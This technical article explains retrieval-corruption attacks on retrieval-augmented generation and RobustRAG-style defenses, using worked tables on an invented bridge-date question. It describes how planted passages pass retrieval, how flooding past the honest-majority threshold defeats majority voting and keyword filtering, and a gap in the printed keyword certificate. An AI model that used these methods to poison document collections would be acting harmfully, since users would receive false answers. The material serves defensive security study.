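# Flooding attacks on voting and isolate-then-aggregate defenses for retrieval-augmented generation

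## Planted passages and defenses that take a vote

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers each question with the help of passages fetched from a collection of documents. A language model on its own cannot draw on anything newer than its training data, and sometimes produces fluent answers that are false. Fetched passages help with both problems, and updating a document collection costs far less than retraining a model. Search engines that show a written answer above their links use RAG, as do many customer-support and company-knowledge assistants.

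Anyone who can add text to the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation system searches may be able to change its answers. Security researchers have built both attacks that do this and defenses against them. One family of defenses gets a separate answer from each retrieved passage and keeps the majority answer, so a few false passages are outvoted. It is still unclear what happens when the attacker supplies most of the retrieved passages.

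### How planted text reaches the model

A RAG system has three parts: the collection, a retriever and a reader. The retriever converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the question's. It returns the k highest-scoring passages, known as the top-k; experiments commonly set k to 5 or 10. The reader is the language model that writes the answer. Its input is a fixed instruction, the question and the top-k passages, ordinarily joined end to end. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write the whole process as

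$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

where q is the question, K the collection, R_k(q, K) the top-k passages, G the reader and a the answer.

The operator of such a system chooses R and G and writes the instruction, but often has little control over K. A public collection may include Wikipedia articles, news archives and crawled web pages, and a private one may include a company wiki, shared documents and user uploads. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe a limited attacker who can edit one public paragraph, create one indexed page or change one entry in an internal knowledge base. This attacker needs no access to the reader, the retriever or the instruction. The planted text can make a false factual claim, and need not contain commands to the model as it would in a prompt injection attack.

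### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

In targeted poisoning, an attacker picks a question and a wrong answer in advance, then plants passages to make the system give that answer. The attack took its standard form in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025). The attacker in that paper cannot see the collection's contents or query the reader.

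Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted passage has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top-k for the target question, since otherwise it never reaches the reader. The generation condition is that the reader gives the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. For example, a passage that merely repeats the question ranks very high but gives the reader no answer. They therefore build each planted passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to assert the false answer.

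Tests of each part alone support this, though not equally on both datasets. On Natural Questions, a public set of real search queries, passages with only the matching part filled the top-k but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Passages with only the assertion produced it 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the assertion alone was similar enough to the question for the retriever to find it, and the attack succeeded every time.

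The main experiment used these two question sets and a third, MS MARCO, with collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. From each set the researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. The retriever returned the top 5 passages. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the system gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

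These figures are history as far as the models go, and the set-up was generous to the attacker. Five planted passages competed for five places and won about 96% of them on Natural Questions, practically all on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO, so the reader had almost no genuine evidence to set against the false answer. A second experiment is more telling about how a reader weighs conflicting passages. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among the five and measured how often the attack worked:

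| Planted passages among the top 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

When one of five passages was false and the other four were genuine, the attack succeeded on about half the questions. Given the error rate without an attack, some of these were probably questions that the genuine passages did not settle anyway. Retrieving more passages did not solve the problem. With k raised to 50 on HotpotQA, planted text made up only about a tenth of the context, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

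Later measurements have found both higher and lower success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack on Natural Questions and measured a 62% success rate, using a language model to judge success. When they added more passages containing the correct answer to the collection, success fell to 11% with a medium number of additions and 3% with a large number. Most of this drop occurred because the retriever returned fewer planted passages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that were retrieved, fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then 0.19. A few planted passages are less likely to be retrieved when many genuine documents contain the correct answer.

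Using a newer reader model is not a reliable defense. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads a false chain of reasoning over several linked documents. Its attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions items when the reader was Gemini 2.0 Flash and on 46.0% when it was the much smaller Llama-2-7B. The paper attributes the difference to larger models being better at joining the pieces of the chain.

### One vote per passage

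The outsized effect of one planted passage has a plain cause. When the passages form a single input, the model's output depends on all of them at once, and no rule limits how far any one can shift it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed to impose such a limit from outside the model. Write p₁ to p_k for the retrieved passages, i for the instruction and ⊕ for joining texts end to end. An ordinary system computes one response,

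$$r = \mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus p_1 \oplus \dots \oplus p_k),$$

while theirs, in its simplest form, computes k separate ones,

$$r_j = \mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus p_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k,$$

and combines them by a fixed rule. This is the isolate-then-aggregate strategy. A planted passage can corrupt the response drawn from it and no other, however cleverly the attacker words it. If the rule is a majority vote, each passage has one vote; the defense that Xiang and colleagues built, RobustRAG, uses less rigid rules because free-text answers rarely match word for word.

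Isolation requires the system to call the model k times instead of once, although the calls can run in parallel. The system may also fail to answer a question whose answer is split between passages, which is one reason Xiang and colleagues let the operator put several passages into each isolated group. The same limitation should weaken an attack like InceptionRAG's, since a model that receives the linked documents separately cannot combine them.

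### What the defenses promise

Xiang and colleagues write k′ for the number of planted passages among the top-k for one question. Their attacker may put any text into those k′ passages, place them at any rank and know everything about the system, including the defense. A certificate is a proof, for a given question, that no such attacker can push the quality of the answer below a stated level τ:

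$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every response } r' \text{ the attacker can cause.}$$

The function M scores a response against the reference answer a. For factual questions it returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a certificate with τ = 1 means the answer stays correct whatever the attacker plants. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with such a certificate.

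A certificate is stronger than a good test result, because a defense that withstands every published attack may still fail against a new one. But the certificate holds only for a particular number of planted passages, k′, and includes no estimate of how many an attacker will actually get into the top-k.

Experiments without proofs report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Papers use different denominators for this rate. *GuardRAG* (2026) counts every attacked question, whether or not the retriever returned a planted passage. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Web Conference 2027), Li, Guo and Xu count only questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top-k, and they call the result exposure-conditional ASR. In their Natural Questions experiments, 94.1% of attacked cases met that condition.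 The undefended system's conditional rate was 0.576, which would be about 0.54 over all cases if the unexposed ones never produced the planted answer. The gap is small there but grows when the retriever misses most of the planted text, so two ASR figures are comparable only if they share a denominator.

Voting defenses assume an honest majority, meaning that planted passages make up fewer than half of the top-k. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a defense that looks for planted passages as geometric outliers, borrows this assumption from Byzantine-robust aggregation, a field of distributed computing that studies how to combine reports from many machines when some may send arbitrary values. The assumption is not quite enough for retrieved text. Xiang and colleagues point out that some genuine passages carry no useful information, so a defense can reasonably be expected to answer correctly only when the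 useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones. If four of ten passages are planted, three give the right answer and three give none, the attacker wins the vote four to three even though most of the passages are genuine.

Xiang and colleagues concentrate on a small k′, arguing that in web search an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. This is a sensible place to start, but the defense then depends heavily on that assumption. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a three-layer defense, acknowledges that its consistency score for passages and its majority vote among several language models both rely on clean evidence outnumbering poisoned evidence. When planted passages made up 80% of the retrieved set, the passage with the highest trust score was a planted one on 63% of HotpotQA questions, 32% of Natural Questions items and 12% of MS MARCO items. The defense would do worse against a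 real attacker, who would not attach the source label that marked the planted documents as poisoned and lowered their trust in these experiments.

### Flooding and the single passage

Attackers have two broad ways to win. One is to make a single passage so effective that the reader adopts its answer over the others. Zhurekbay and colleagues insert one document of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason for preferring the wrong one. They tested this attack and four earlier single-document attacks on eight language models and found that none was strongest on all of them. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another one-passage attack, had the highest attack success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of question set and model and tied for the highest in the twelfth. Some rival attacks put planted text at the top of the ranking more often but still did worse in most combinations.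 This is consistent with wording mattering more than rank here, though the comparison rests on single runs.

Isolation directly counters this kind of attack by limiting the planted passage to one vote, but one vote can be enough when few genuine passages answer the question. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defenses, including RobustRAG, and some attacks succeeded against each of them in some settings.

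The other way is flooding, which means planting enough agreeing passages to outnumber the genuine evidence in the top-k. The wording of each passage matters less, provided that the retriever returns it and the reader takes the false answer from it, the same two conditions as in PoisonedRAG. The planted passages can be a tiny part of the collection, because the retriever selects only five or ten passages on a question from millions. Li and colleagues use the term "retrieved majority" for the case where planted passages fill more than half of those places. The honest-majority assumption is then false, a certificate for a smaller k′ no longer applies, and the rule meant to suppress a lone false passage favours the false answer.

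A small invented case makes the counting concrete. Someone asks when a certain bridge opened. The true year is 1932, and the retriever returns ten genuine passages:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year given | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | 1931 | 1932 | 1932 | none | 1932 | none | none |

Six passages give the correct year, 1932. The passage at rank 4 contains an unintentional error, and those at ranks 7, 9 and 10 mention the bridge without a date. The attacker wants the system to answer 1947. A single well-made passage might be enough if the reader receives all ten passages at once, but if the system takes a vote, the attacker has to get enough passages with 1947 into the top ten to outnumber those with 1932.

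## Majority voting and keyword counting

The number of planted passages an attacker needs to change the answer to the bridge question depends on how the defense divides the passages and how it combines the answers. RobustRAG takes a plain majority vote when the possible answers form a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice question. For free-text answers, one of its rules counts keywords instead.

### Groups of passages

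RobustRAG cuts the ranked list into groups of ω neighbouring passages and sends each group to the reader separately. The number of separate answers is

$$m = \lceil k/\omega \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ω = 1 every passage forms its own group. A larger ω saves calls to the model and lets the reader combine facts from neighbouring passages, but it also lets one planted passage corrupt the answer drawn from a whole group. If k is 10 and ω is 2, three planted passages in three different groups can corrupt three answers out of five, although seven of the ten passages are genuine. The same arithmetic for other group sizes, with k = 10, gives:

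| Passages per group (ω) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers (m) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Planted passages that can corrupt more than half of the answers | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With ω = 10 the reader receives all the passages at once, as in an ordinary RAG system, and the protection disappears.

These numbers are for an attacker who can place each planted passage in a different group. The proofs allow this because their attacker chooses the ranks. A real attacker has less control, because planted passages written to match the question tend to rank high and therefore next to one another. Three of them at ranks 1 to 3 would fall into only two of the five groups.

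A certificate has to cover every possible placement of the planted passages. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with six passages, groups of two and one planted passage. The planted passage pushes the sixth genuine passage off the list and can land at any of six ranks. These six placements leave only three different pairs of clean groups, because the other groups stay the same whichever position the planted passage takes within its group. The procedure certifies the answer for each pair and keeps the worst result. If the planted passages could reach every group, no clean answer would remain, so the operator has to choose a small enough group size ω to prevent that. Below, ω is 1 unless stated otherwise.

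### One passage that claims many authorities

The one-vote limit also applies to attacks that fake agreement inside a single document. In *ToxicRAG*, the planted passage acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. The default setting is 15 such names in a passage of at most 220 words. A reader model that receives this passage alongside four others therefore sees fifteen apparent endorsements of the new answer. The attack success rate was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO, depending on which of four small language models wrote the answers.

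Under isolation, the reader would probably still give the false answer when it received that passage alone. The attack checks each passage this way against a test model and revises it, up to twice by default, if the test model does not give the planted answer. But the system would count only one false answer, even if that answer contained fifteen names. The number of names seems to have mattered little even without isolation, since success varied only slightly when the researchers asked for 5 to 25.

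This conclusion follows from how the vote works, but nobody has tested it for this attack. *ToxicRAG* reports no results against RobustRAG or any other defense and lists such tests as future work. Any voting scheme would also struggle on its test collections. For Natural Questions, they held only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so a vote might often end in a one-to-one tie. For HotpotQA, they held 200, two per question, but those questions need facts from more than one article, so neither passage alone may be enough for an answer and a single planted vote could win unopposed.

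The closest direct evidence comes from Xiang and colleagues, who repeated the false content ten times inside one planted passage to simulate a strong attacker. With GPT-3.5 answering questions about recent news from ten passages, the attack succeeded on 31.6% of questions against an ordinary system and on 4.6% against keyword counting. Repeating content within a passage doesn't help the attacker when the system counts each passage once, but repeating it across several passages can, because the limit applies to each passage rather than each author.

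### The lead that a vote needs

The certificate for a majority vote relies on the attacker being unable to change the genuine passages or their order. Since the list has a fixed length, k′ planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine passages, wherever the planted ones rank. The first k − k′ genuine passages therefore always stay.

Let N(a) be the number of these remaining passages from which the reader draws the answer a. Call the most common answer a₁ and the runner-up a₂. The planted passages cannot take votes away from a₁, and they can add at most k′ votes to any rival. After the attack, a₁ has at least N(a₁) votes and no rival has more than N(a₂) + k′. So a₁ wins whenever

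$$N(a_1) - N(a_2) > k'.$$

The inequality also covers an answer that the attacker invents, because that answer starts with zero votes, no more than the runner-up. If a₁ is correct, the certificate holds with τ = 1. The condition is tight because an attacker who gives all k′ votes to the runner-up gets at least a tie when the lead is k′ or less.

The genuine passages about the bridge give six votes to 1932 and one to 1931. For each attack size, the table shows the remaining genuine votes and the result if the planted passages all give 1947 or all repeat the existing error, 1931.

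| Planted passages (k′) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine votes for 1932 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Genuine votes for 1931 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead of 1932 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Certificate holds | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1932 against 1947, if all plants give 1947 | 6–1 | 6–2 | 5–3 | 5–4 | 4–5 |
| 1932 against 1931, if all plants give 1931 | 6–2 | 6–3 | 5–4 | 5–5 | 4–6 |

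With three planted passages, 1932 leads by five votes to one among the other passages, and no wording of the planted ones can overturn that lead. With four, the lead is no longer larger than k′. Four planted votes for 1947 would still lose, five to four, but four for 1931 would produce a five-to-five tie, and the outcome would depend on how the system breaks ties. With five, 1947 wins outright, even though planted passages make up only half of the top ten, one short of a majority.

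Because of the honest mistake at rank 4, an attacker therefore needs one fewer vote. An attacker who wants the answer to be 1947 has to match all the remaining votes for 1932, while one who would accept any wrong year only has to make up the difference in votes between 1932 and 1931. The certificate has to cover both attackers.

The order of the genuine passages also matters. In the example, the attack first pushes out the passages at ranks 9 and 10, which have no dates, so the correct answer loses no votes. If the three undated passages had ranked first instead, three planted passages would push out three votes for 1932 and leave three, and the tie would be forced if all three planted passages gave 1947. The same ten passages would then have a certificate for two planted passages but not for three. Even if all ten passages give the correct year, the certificate holds only while 10 − k′ exceeds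 k′, so it covers at most four planted passages.

Some attackers can edit a genuine passage instead of adding one, for example by changing a public wiki page. Each edit can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to a rival, so the lead, counted over the whole top-k, must exceed 2k′. The bridge question has a lead of five, so it withstands two such edits. Xiang and colleagues evaluated both attacks on multiple-choice news questions with one corrupted passage out of ten. Certified accuracy was 71% against injection and 59% against modification.

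Computing a certificate requires the genuine passages and the reference answer. Researchers can do this on a test set, but the operator of a live system has neither and so cannot do it for a user's question.

### Counting keywords instead of whole answers

To a program that compares strings, "Mount Everest" and "Everest" are two different answers with one vote each. RobustRAG's keyword aggregation breaks the answers into words and phrases and counts those. The algorithm runs as follows:

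1. Start with an empty table of keyword counts and set n, the number of usable answers, to zero.
2. For each passage, ask the reader to answer the question from that passage alone, and to reply "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information.
3. Skip any reply that contains "I don't know". For every other reply, add one to n.
4. Extract the distinct keywords from the reply and add one to the count of each.
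5. When all passages are done, set the threshold μ = min(α·n, β).
6. Keep every keyword whose count is at least μ.
7. Sort the surviving keywords alphabetically, put them into a new prompt with the question, and return the reader's reply as the final answer.

Keywords are the words likely to carry content: nouns, proper names, numerals (including years), adjectives, adverbs and symbols, but not verbs. They are reduced to their dictionary form, and runs of them also count as phrases. The answers "Mount Everest" and "Everest" both add one to the count for "Everest", so they now support each other.

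Step 4 preserves the effect of isolation. Each answer adds at most one to a word's count, however often it repeats the word, so k′ planted passages can raise any count by at most k′. Step 7 also preserves this effect because the final prompt contains no passages. Planted text can influence the last call to the model only through keywords that pass the threshold.

The threshold μ is α times the number of usable answers, capped at β. Scaling μ with the number of answers keeps the filter from removing everything when only two or three passages are relevant. The current defaults are α = 0.2 and β = 3. The 2024 version of the paper used α = 0.3 for short answers, with the same β.

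With ten passages and the current defaults, the cap β never applies, because n is at most 10 and β takes effect only with 15 or more usable answers. The threshold α·n is therefore at most 2, so two votes are always enough to pass the filter.

### Two planted passages on the bridge question

Suppose the reader replies to each passage with only a year. Without an attack, there are seven usable answers and the threshold μ is 1.4. The wrong answer, 1931, appears only once, so the filter removes it and only 1932 reaches the final prompt.

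Suppose the attacker plants two passages that give 1947. They push out the undated passages at ranks 9 and 10, so the seven genuine answers remain and n rises to 9. The threshold becomes 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so 1947 passes with two votes and 1932 passes with six. The table shows the same attack with more planted passages.

| Planted passages giving 1947 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
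| Usable answers (n) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold (μ) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Votes for 1932 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Votes for 1947 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Years in the final prompt | 1932 | 1932 | 1932, 1947 | 1932, 1947 | 1932, 1947 | 1947 |

The final prompt is the same with two planted passages as with eight. It lists the surviving keywords alphabetically without their counts, and the template in Xiang and colleagues' appendix introduces them only as word suggestions from experts. The model therefore has to choose between two years with no indication of which one most passages supported, whether the split was six to two or two to eight.

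The model may still choose correctly if it learned the year in training, but this is a weak fallback. In the RobustRAG experiments, GPT-3.5 without retrieval correctly answered about 25% of Natural Questions items and 2% of the questions about recent news. Newer models have probably memorized more.

Leaving out the counts makes the proof easier. With an alphabetical list of bare words, the final prompt depends only on which keywords survive, so the certification procedure can check each possible set. If the prompt also showed the counts, the procedure would have to check every count an attacker could produce for every surviving word. The number of cases would still be finite but would grow quickly.

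An attacker who repeats an error already present in the genuine passages needs to plant even fewer. If one of the ten passages is planted and gives 1931, that year rises to two votes out of eight usable answers. This exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so 1931 joins 1932 in the final prompt. Without the planted passage, the defense would have filtered out 1931.

Removing the correct year from the prompt is much harder. Eight planted passages leave two genuine votes for 1932, which still meets the threshold, so the attacker needs a ninth to remove the year. Keyword counting therefore keeps the correct answer available under heavy flooding, when a majority vote returns 1947. With two, three or four planted passages, however, a majority vote still returns 1932, while keyword counting already includes both years in the prompt.

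### What the keyword certificate covers

The certificate for keyword counting starts, like the one for voting, from the first k − k′ genuine passages. It counts the keywords in their answers and then considers what the attacker can add. Some planted passages might lead the reader to reply "I don't know", which leaves n unchanged, so the procedure repeats its analysis for every number j of planted passages that do produce an answer, from 0 to k′. If the genuine passages give n₀ usable answers, the threshold in each case is

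$$\mu_j = \min(\alpha (n_0 + j),\ \beta).$$

A keyword's count c among the genuine answers then puts it in one of three classes:

| Class | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always kept | c ≥ μⱼ | The attacker cannot lower a count |
| Never kept | c < μⱼ − j | Even j extra votes leave it below the threshold |
| Attacker's choice | μⱼ − j ≤ c < μⱼ | It survives only if the attacker adds enough votes |

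The procedure combines the always-kept keywords with every subset of the attacker's-choice keywords, runs the final prompt for each combination, and scores each reply. The lowest score is τ. The number of subsets doubles with each additional attacker's-choice keyword, so when there are more than 15, the procedure skips the enumeration and sets τ to 0.

The bridge question with one planted passage has seven genuine answers. If the planted passage also yields an answer, the threshold is 1.6. With six votes, 1932 is always kept. With one vote, 1931 falls between 0.6 and 1.6, so the attacker can decide whether it is kept. The procedure runs the final prompt once with 1932 alone and once with both years, and the certificate holds if the reader gives the correct year both times. Xiang and colleagues score a reply as correct when the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so a reply naming both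 years would also pass.

The printed procedure has a gap when there are two planted passages. If both yield answers, the threshold is 1.8 and μⱼ − j is −0.2. Every keyword with zero genuine votes then meets the condition for the attacker's choice, including 1947 and any word the attacker invents. But the pseudocode draws its candidates from the table of keywords found in genuine answers, which does not include 1947. It tests 1932 alone and 1932 with 1931, and returns τ = 1 if the reader passes both tests. It never tests 1932 with 1947, the prompt that the two-passage flood produces, so it could certify a question whose answer the attack changes.

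The accompanying theorem covers all attacks only if no invented keyword can reach the threshold, which requires

$$k' < \min(\alpha (n_0 + k'),\ \beta).$$

An implementation can close the gap by returning τ = 0 whenever this condition fails. The printed algorithm has no such check, so the certified accuracies for keyword counting at larger k′ are sound only if the code that produced them includes it. With this check, the defaults α = 0.2 and β = 3 allow no certificate for two planted passages in a top-10 list, because the right-hand side of the condition is at most 2. For one planted passage, they allow a certificate only when at least five of the nine remaining genuine passages yield an answer. The gap does not affect the certificate for majority voting, whose inequality already covers invented answers.

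### How far below half an attack can begin

Ignoring the cap β, an invented keyword survives if planted answers make up at least a share α of all usable answers, where α is one fifth by default. With α = 0.3, an attack on the bridge question would need three planted passages giving 1947, or two repeating 1931.

Retrieving more passages also raises the number of planted passages an attacker needs against a majority vote, but it raises the keyword threshold only up to the cap β. If all the genuine passages agree, an attacker needs 5 planted passages to tie a vote over 10 passages and 10 to tie a vote over 20. With keyword counting, the cap fixes the threshold at three votes once there are 15 usable answers, so three planted passages are enough in both a top-20 list, where they make up 15% of the passages, and a top-50 list, where they make up 6%.

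Questions are even easier to attack when few passages are informative. With five or fewer usable answers, including the planted one, μ is at most 1, so a single planted passage can put any keyword into the final prompt. Larger groups have the same effect because they produce fewer answers. Ten passages in groups of two yield at most five answers, so under the default settings one corrupted group is always enough to insert a keyword.

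Raising α and β would make the filter stricter, but it could also remove genuine keywords, because correct free-text answers do not always share their wording. In the 2024 version, Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds improved certified accuracy on news questions but lowered accuracy without an attack from 59% to as low as 52%.

Even if the attacker's keyword survives the filter, the model may still pick the correct one. How often it does so when the prompt contains both years has to be measured, and the low attack success rate for GPT-3.5 does not settle it. That experiment planted one passage among ten, and when a question has six or more usable answers, the filter removes an invented keyword that appears in only one of them before the model has to choose.

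## Adding up next-word probabilities, and what RobustRAG certifies

Keyword counting suits answers of a few words, but a paragraph-long reply, such as a short biography, loses much of its content when reduced to a list of frequent words. For these replies, Xiang and colleagues gave RobustRAG a second rule, secure decoding aggregation, which combines the passages while the model is still writing.

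A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. In an ordinary RAG system they depend on all the passages at once. Decoding aggregation computes a separate set of probabilities from each passage and adds the sets together:

1. For each passage, compute the probability that the model would reply "I don't know" from that passage alone. Drop the passage if this probability is γ or more (0.99 by default).
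2. For each remaining passage j, compute the vector vⱼ of next-token probabilities, given the question, that passage and the reply so far.
3. Add the vectors and find the two tokens with the highest sums, p₁ and p₂.
4. If p₁ − p₂ is greater than a threshold η, append the top token to the reply. Otherwise append the token that the model would choose with no passages at all.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the reply ends or reaches its maximum length.

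If J is the set of passages that survive step 1, the choice at each step is

$$\hat v = \sum_{j \in J} v_j, \qquad t^* = \begin{cases} t_1 & \text{if } p_1 - p_2 > \eta \\ t_{\text{nor}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where t₁ is the token with the highest sum and t_nor is the no-retrieval token. An attacker cannot change what the model would write without passages, so the fallback is safe from planted text, though it is only as good as the model's memory. In long replies it costs little, because many words follow from the sentence so far. Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for biographies.

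The filter in step 1 removes very few passages. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 95% for a passage that mentions the bridge without a date, the passage stays in the sum and adds most of its weight to the first token of "I don't know". Several such passages can push the system towards not answering.

Before RobustRAG, the RAG-Token model in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) also added next-token probabilities across documents, but it weighted each document by its retrieval probability. *CONCORD* (2026) uses a similar relevance-weighted sum to divide work between a device and a cloud server. RobustRAG gives every passage the same weight. Weighting by relevance would undermine the defense, because planted passages that match the question closely would count for more than genuine ones.

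### How far a planted passage can move the sum

Every probability is between 0 and 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's sum, however strongly its text asserts the false answer, and it cannot subtract anything. This argument would fail for logits, the raw model scores, because they have no upper limit. RobustRAG's proof would therefore not carry over to the method in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026), which combines logits from separately processed documents for efficiency rather than security.

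The certificate starts, as for majority voting, from the first k − k′ genuine passages, with one passage per group. Let A be the highest token sum among them and B the second highest. The planted passages can shrink or widen the lead A − B by at most k′. Four cases follow:

- **A − B > η + k′.** The system always chooses the top token, because the lead stays above η even if every planted passage puts all its probability on the runner-up.
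- **|η − k′| < A − B ≤ η + k′.** The attacker can choose between the top token and the no-retrieval token, but cannot bring in a third.
- **0 < A − B ≤ η − k′.** The system always chooses the no-retrieval token, because no attack can lift the lead above η.
- **Any other lead.** The attacker may be able to insert a token of their choice. The procedure stops and sets τ to 0.

The procedure applies this test at every token and follows both branches whenever the second case occurs. It then scores every reply the attacker could cause and takes the lowest score as τ.

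With η = 0 the two middle cases disappear, and the condition becomes A − B > k′. This is the inequality for majority voting with probabilities in place of votes, but it has to hold at every token of the reply. Even if the genuine passages agree on the year, the certificate fails at the first word if the model is undecided between two ways of starting the sentence.

A larger η makes certification easier to complete. Once η is at least k′, the fourth case can arise only from an exact tie, so the attacker can no longer insert arbitrary words. But more of the reply then comes from the model's memory. With η = 4, at least five passages must support a token before the system uses it, even when there is no attack.

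Branching can also make the calculation very long, since every occurrence of the second case may double the number of possible replies. When there were more than about a thousand possible replies, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random sample of 100 and reported the lowest score. This gives an estimate, not a certificate, because the sample may miss the worst reply. They mark the two biography results obtained this way.

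### A confident minority on the bridge question

Adding probabilities gives more weight to passages that make the model more certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the year in each dated genuine passage and 0.98 to the year in each planted one. A genuine article may mention the start of construction, the opening and a later repair, while an attacker can write a passage that is unambiguous about the year. Suppose also that each year is a single token, that the remaining probability goes to other tokens, and that the filter drops the undated passages.

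| Planted passages (k′) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages giving 1932 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum for 1932 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.80 |
| Sum for 1931 without planted support | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lead of 1932 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.10 |
| Certificate holds (η = 0) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sum for 1947, if all plants give 1947 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 4.90 |
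| Sum for 1931, if all plants give 1931 | 1.68 | 2.66 | 3.64 | 4.62 | 5.60 |

Five genuine passages give 1932 a sum of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, and four planted passages give 1947 a sum of 4 × 0.98 = 3.92. The system answers 1947, although a majority vote would still return 1932 by five to four. The four planted passages would win whenever the genuine passages give 1932 an average probability below 0.784. An attacker who repeats the existing error, 1931, needs only three planted passages.

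The certificate is therefore weaker than majority voting's, covering two planted passages instead of three, because each passage in the genuine lead counts for 0.7 while the proof allows each planted passage a full 1. Adding probabilities can also favour the defender, since a planted passage that leaves the model unsure adds much less than 1.

The threshold η offers some protection. With η = 1, the lead of 1947 over 1932 is only 0.42, so the system falls back on the year the model would give without documents. A fifth planted passage widens the lead to 2.1, and the system answers 1947 again.

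Real models may split a year into several tokens, which changes the totals. If the model writes one digit at a time, the mistaken passage also supports the third digit of 1932, because 1931 has the same third digit. With four planted passages, that digit would then lead the planted answer's digit by 4.2 to 3.92.

### What RobustRAG certified

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on three older language models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They sampled 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. They used the RealtimeQA questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. A fourth task asked for biographies of 50 people. Google Search supplied ten passages per question, and the main certificates cover one planted passage among the ten.

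The table gives accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy, both as rounded percentages. The multiple-choice results use majority voting. The rows for the model alone show its accuracy without any passages.

| Task and rule | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, majority vote | 81 / 71 | 78 / 69 | 76 / 70 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 71 / 38 | 64 / 34 | 56 / 38 |
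| RealtimeQA, decoding | 62 / 37 | 61 / 31 | not run |
| RealtimeQA, model alone | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 / 26 | 56 / 31 | 54 / 37 |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 62 / 29 | 53 / 36 | not run |
| Natural Questions, model alone | 30 | 10 | 25 |

Decoding aggregation needs the probabilities of every next token. GPT-3.5 was available only through a paid interface that returned them for one token per call, so the researchers left it out of those tests.

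Certified accuracy was about half as high on free-text questions as on multiple-choice ones. With 100 questions, the margin of error is roughly nine or ten percentage points, so most differences between keyword counting and decoding are too small to interpret.

The keyword results also depend on the check missing from the printed procedure. With one planted passage, its absence affects any question for which four or fewer of the remaining genuine passages yield an answer. The decoding results are unaffected, because the four cases already allow for tokens that the attacker invents.

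Planted text cannot affect a model that never reads documents, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B alone scored 30%, slightly above its certified accuracy with retrieval under either rule. Retrieval did double its accuracy when there was no attack. On recent news, where the model's memory was nearly useless, certified accuracy was 38% with retrieval and 8% without it.

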